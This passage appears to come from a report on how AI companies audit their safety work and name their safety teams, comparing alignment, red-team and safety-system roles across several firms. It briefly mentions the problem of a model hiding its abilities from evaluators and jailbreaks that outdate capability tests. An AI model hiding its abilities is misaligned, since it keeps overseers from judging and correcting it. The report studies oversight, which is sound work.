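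These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it writes down. Large technology companies have internal auditors, but Schuett found that these auditors tended to neglect AI's risks to society, while smaller AI developers usually had no internal audit team. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and set up an independent audit.

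Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things that auditors could examine:

- The model, including whether tests of its dangerous abilities are valid. These audits need scarce experts and go out of date quickly as people invent new jailbreaks.
- The systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring. Ordinary security auditors already have many of the necessary skills.
- The company's governance, including who can stop a release and whether warnings reach them. These audits are the cheapest and stay useful for longest.

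Companies already pay for outside tests of their models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone audits the companies' governance. A governance auditor could ask, for example, why OpenAI let a hacking evaluation continue despite the warning signs in June 2026.

Some evidence suggests that internal audit helps. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But the sample was small, perceived risk may differ from real risk, and none of the companies had to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities.

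Outsiders could do part of the job. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent organisations with secure access to companies' private information audit how those companies use models internally and make safety decisions. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a step towards this. However, an auditor who visits once a year will miss things that an employee would notice.

### One name, several jobs

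The table compares four labels across companies.

| Label | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | A research team, though Safety Systems does some alignment work too | Training, testing and Claude's character | A team that also includes interpretability and helps assess severe risks | At Meta, one of three jobs in a single team's name |
| Red team | Testing safeguards and capabilities | Mostly research on what models can do | Separate teams for attacking systems and provoking forbidden content | At Microsoft, one team does both |
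| Responsibility, or "responsible" | Not a prominent team name | An officer who oversees the policy on severe risks | A group that tests for weapons risks and studies psychological effects | Product reviews at Microsoft; severe-risk tests at Amazon |
| Safety systems | A large organisation for evaluations, safeguards and model policy | No known team; Safeguards and Alignment cover much of the work | No known team | No known team |

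Even the safety documents have different names. Stelling and colleagues list seven terms for basically one kind of safety framework, including "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy".

Team names mislead mainly because they often stay the same when the work changes. Companies kept the name "red team" when the work spread from computer security to chatbots, and DeepMind's alignment team kept its name when it began spending more time on Gemini.

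**Recruitment** probably affects team names too, but the evidence is weaker. A machine-learning researcher may apply to an alignment team but ignore an ad for a compliance job, even if the work overlaps. Schuett considered whether AI companies could hire risk managers more easily if they adopted a structure familiar from banking, and guessed that the effect would be small.

Publicity gives companies a reason to use the word "safety" loosely. Ren and colleagues argue that companies report safety scores that track capability in order to look responsible, and that researchers describe ordinary work as safety to win grants. They also say people often treat research as safety-related just because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. They give examples of misleading benchmarking, such as Google DeepMind's use of an easy version of BBQ, but no direct evidence of anyone's motives,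 and a company could make the same mistake through carelessness.

Laws are starting to make document names more alike. New York replaced its term, "safety and security protocol", with California's "frontier AI framework". But companies may add a legal document to the one they already had, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework. None of these laws standardises team names.

Some teams have different names because they use different methods. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Google's Content Adversarial Red Team both test what a model will do under pressure, but Anthropic's team needs people who can find flaws in a browser, while Google's needs people who understand child safety.
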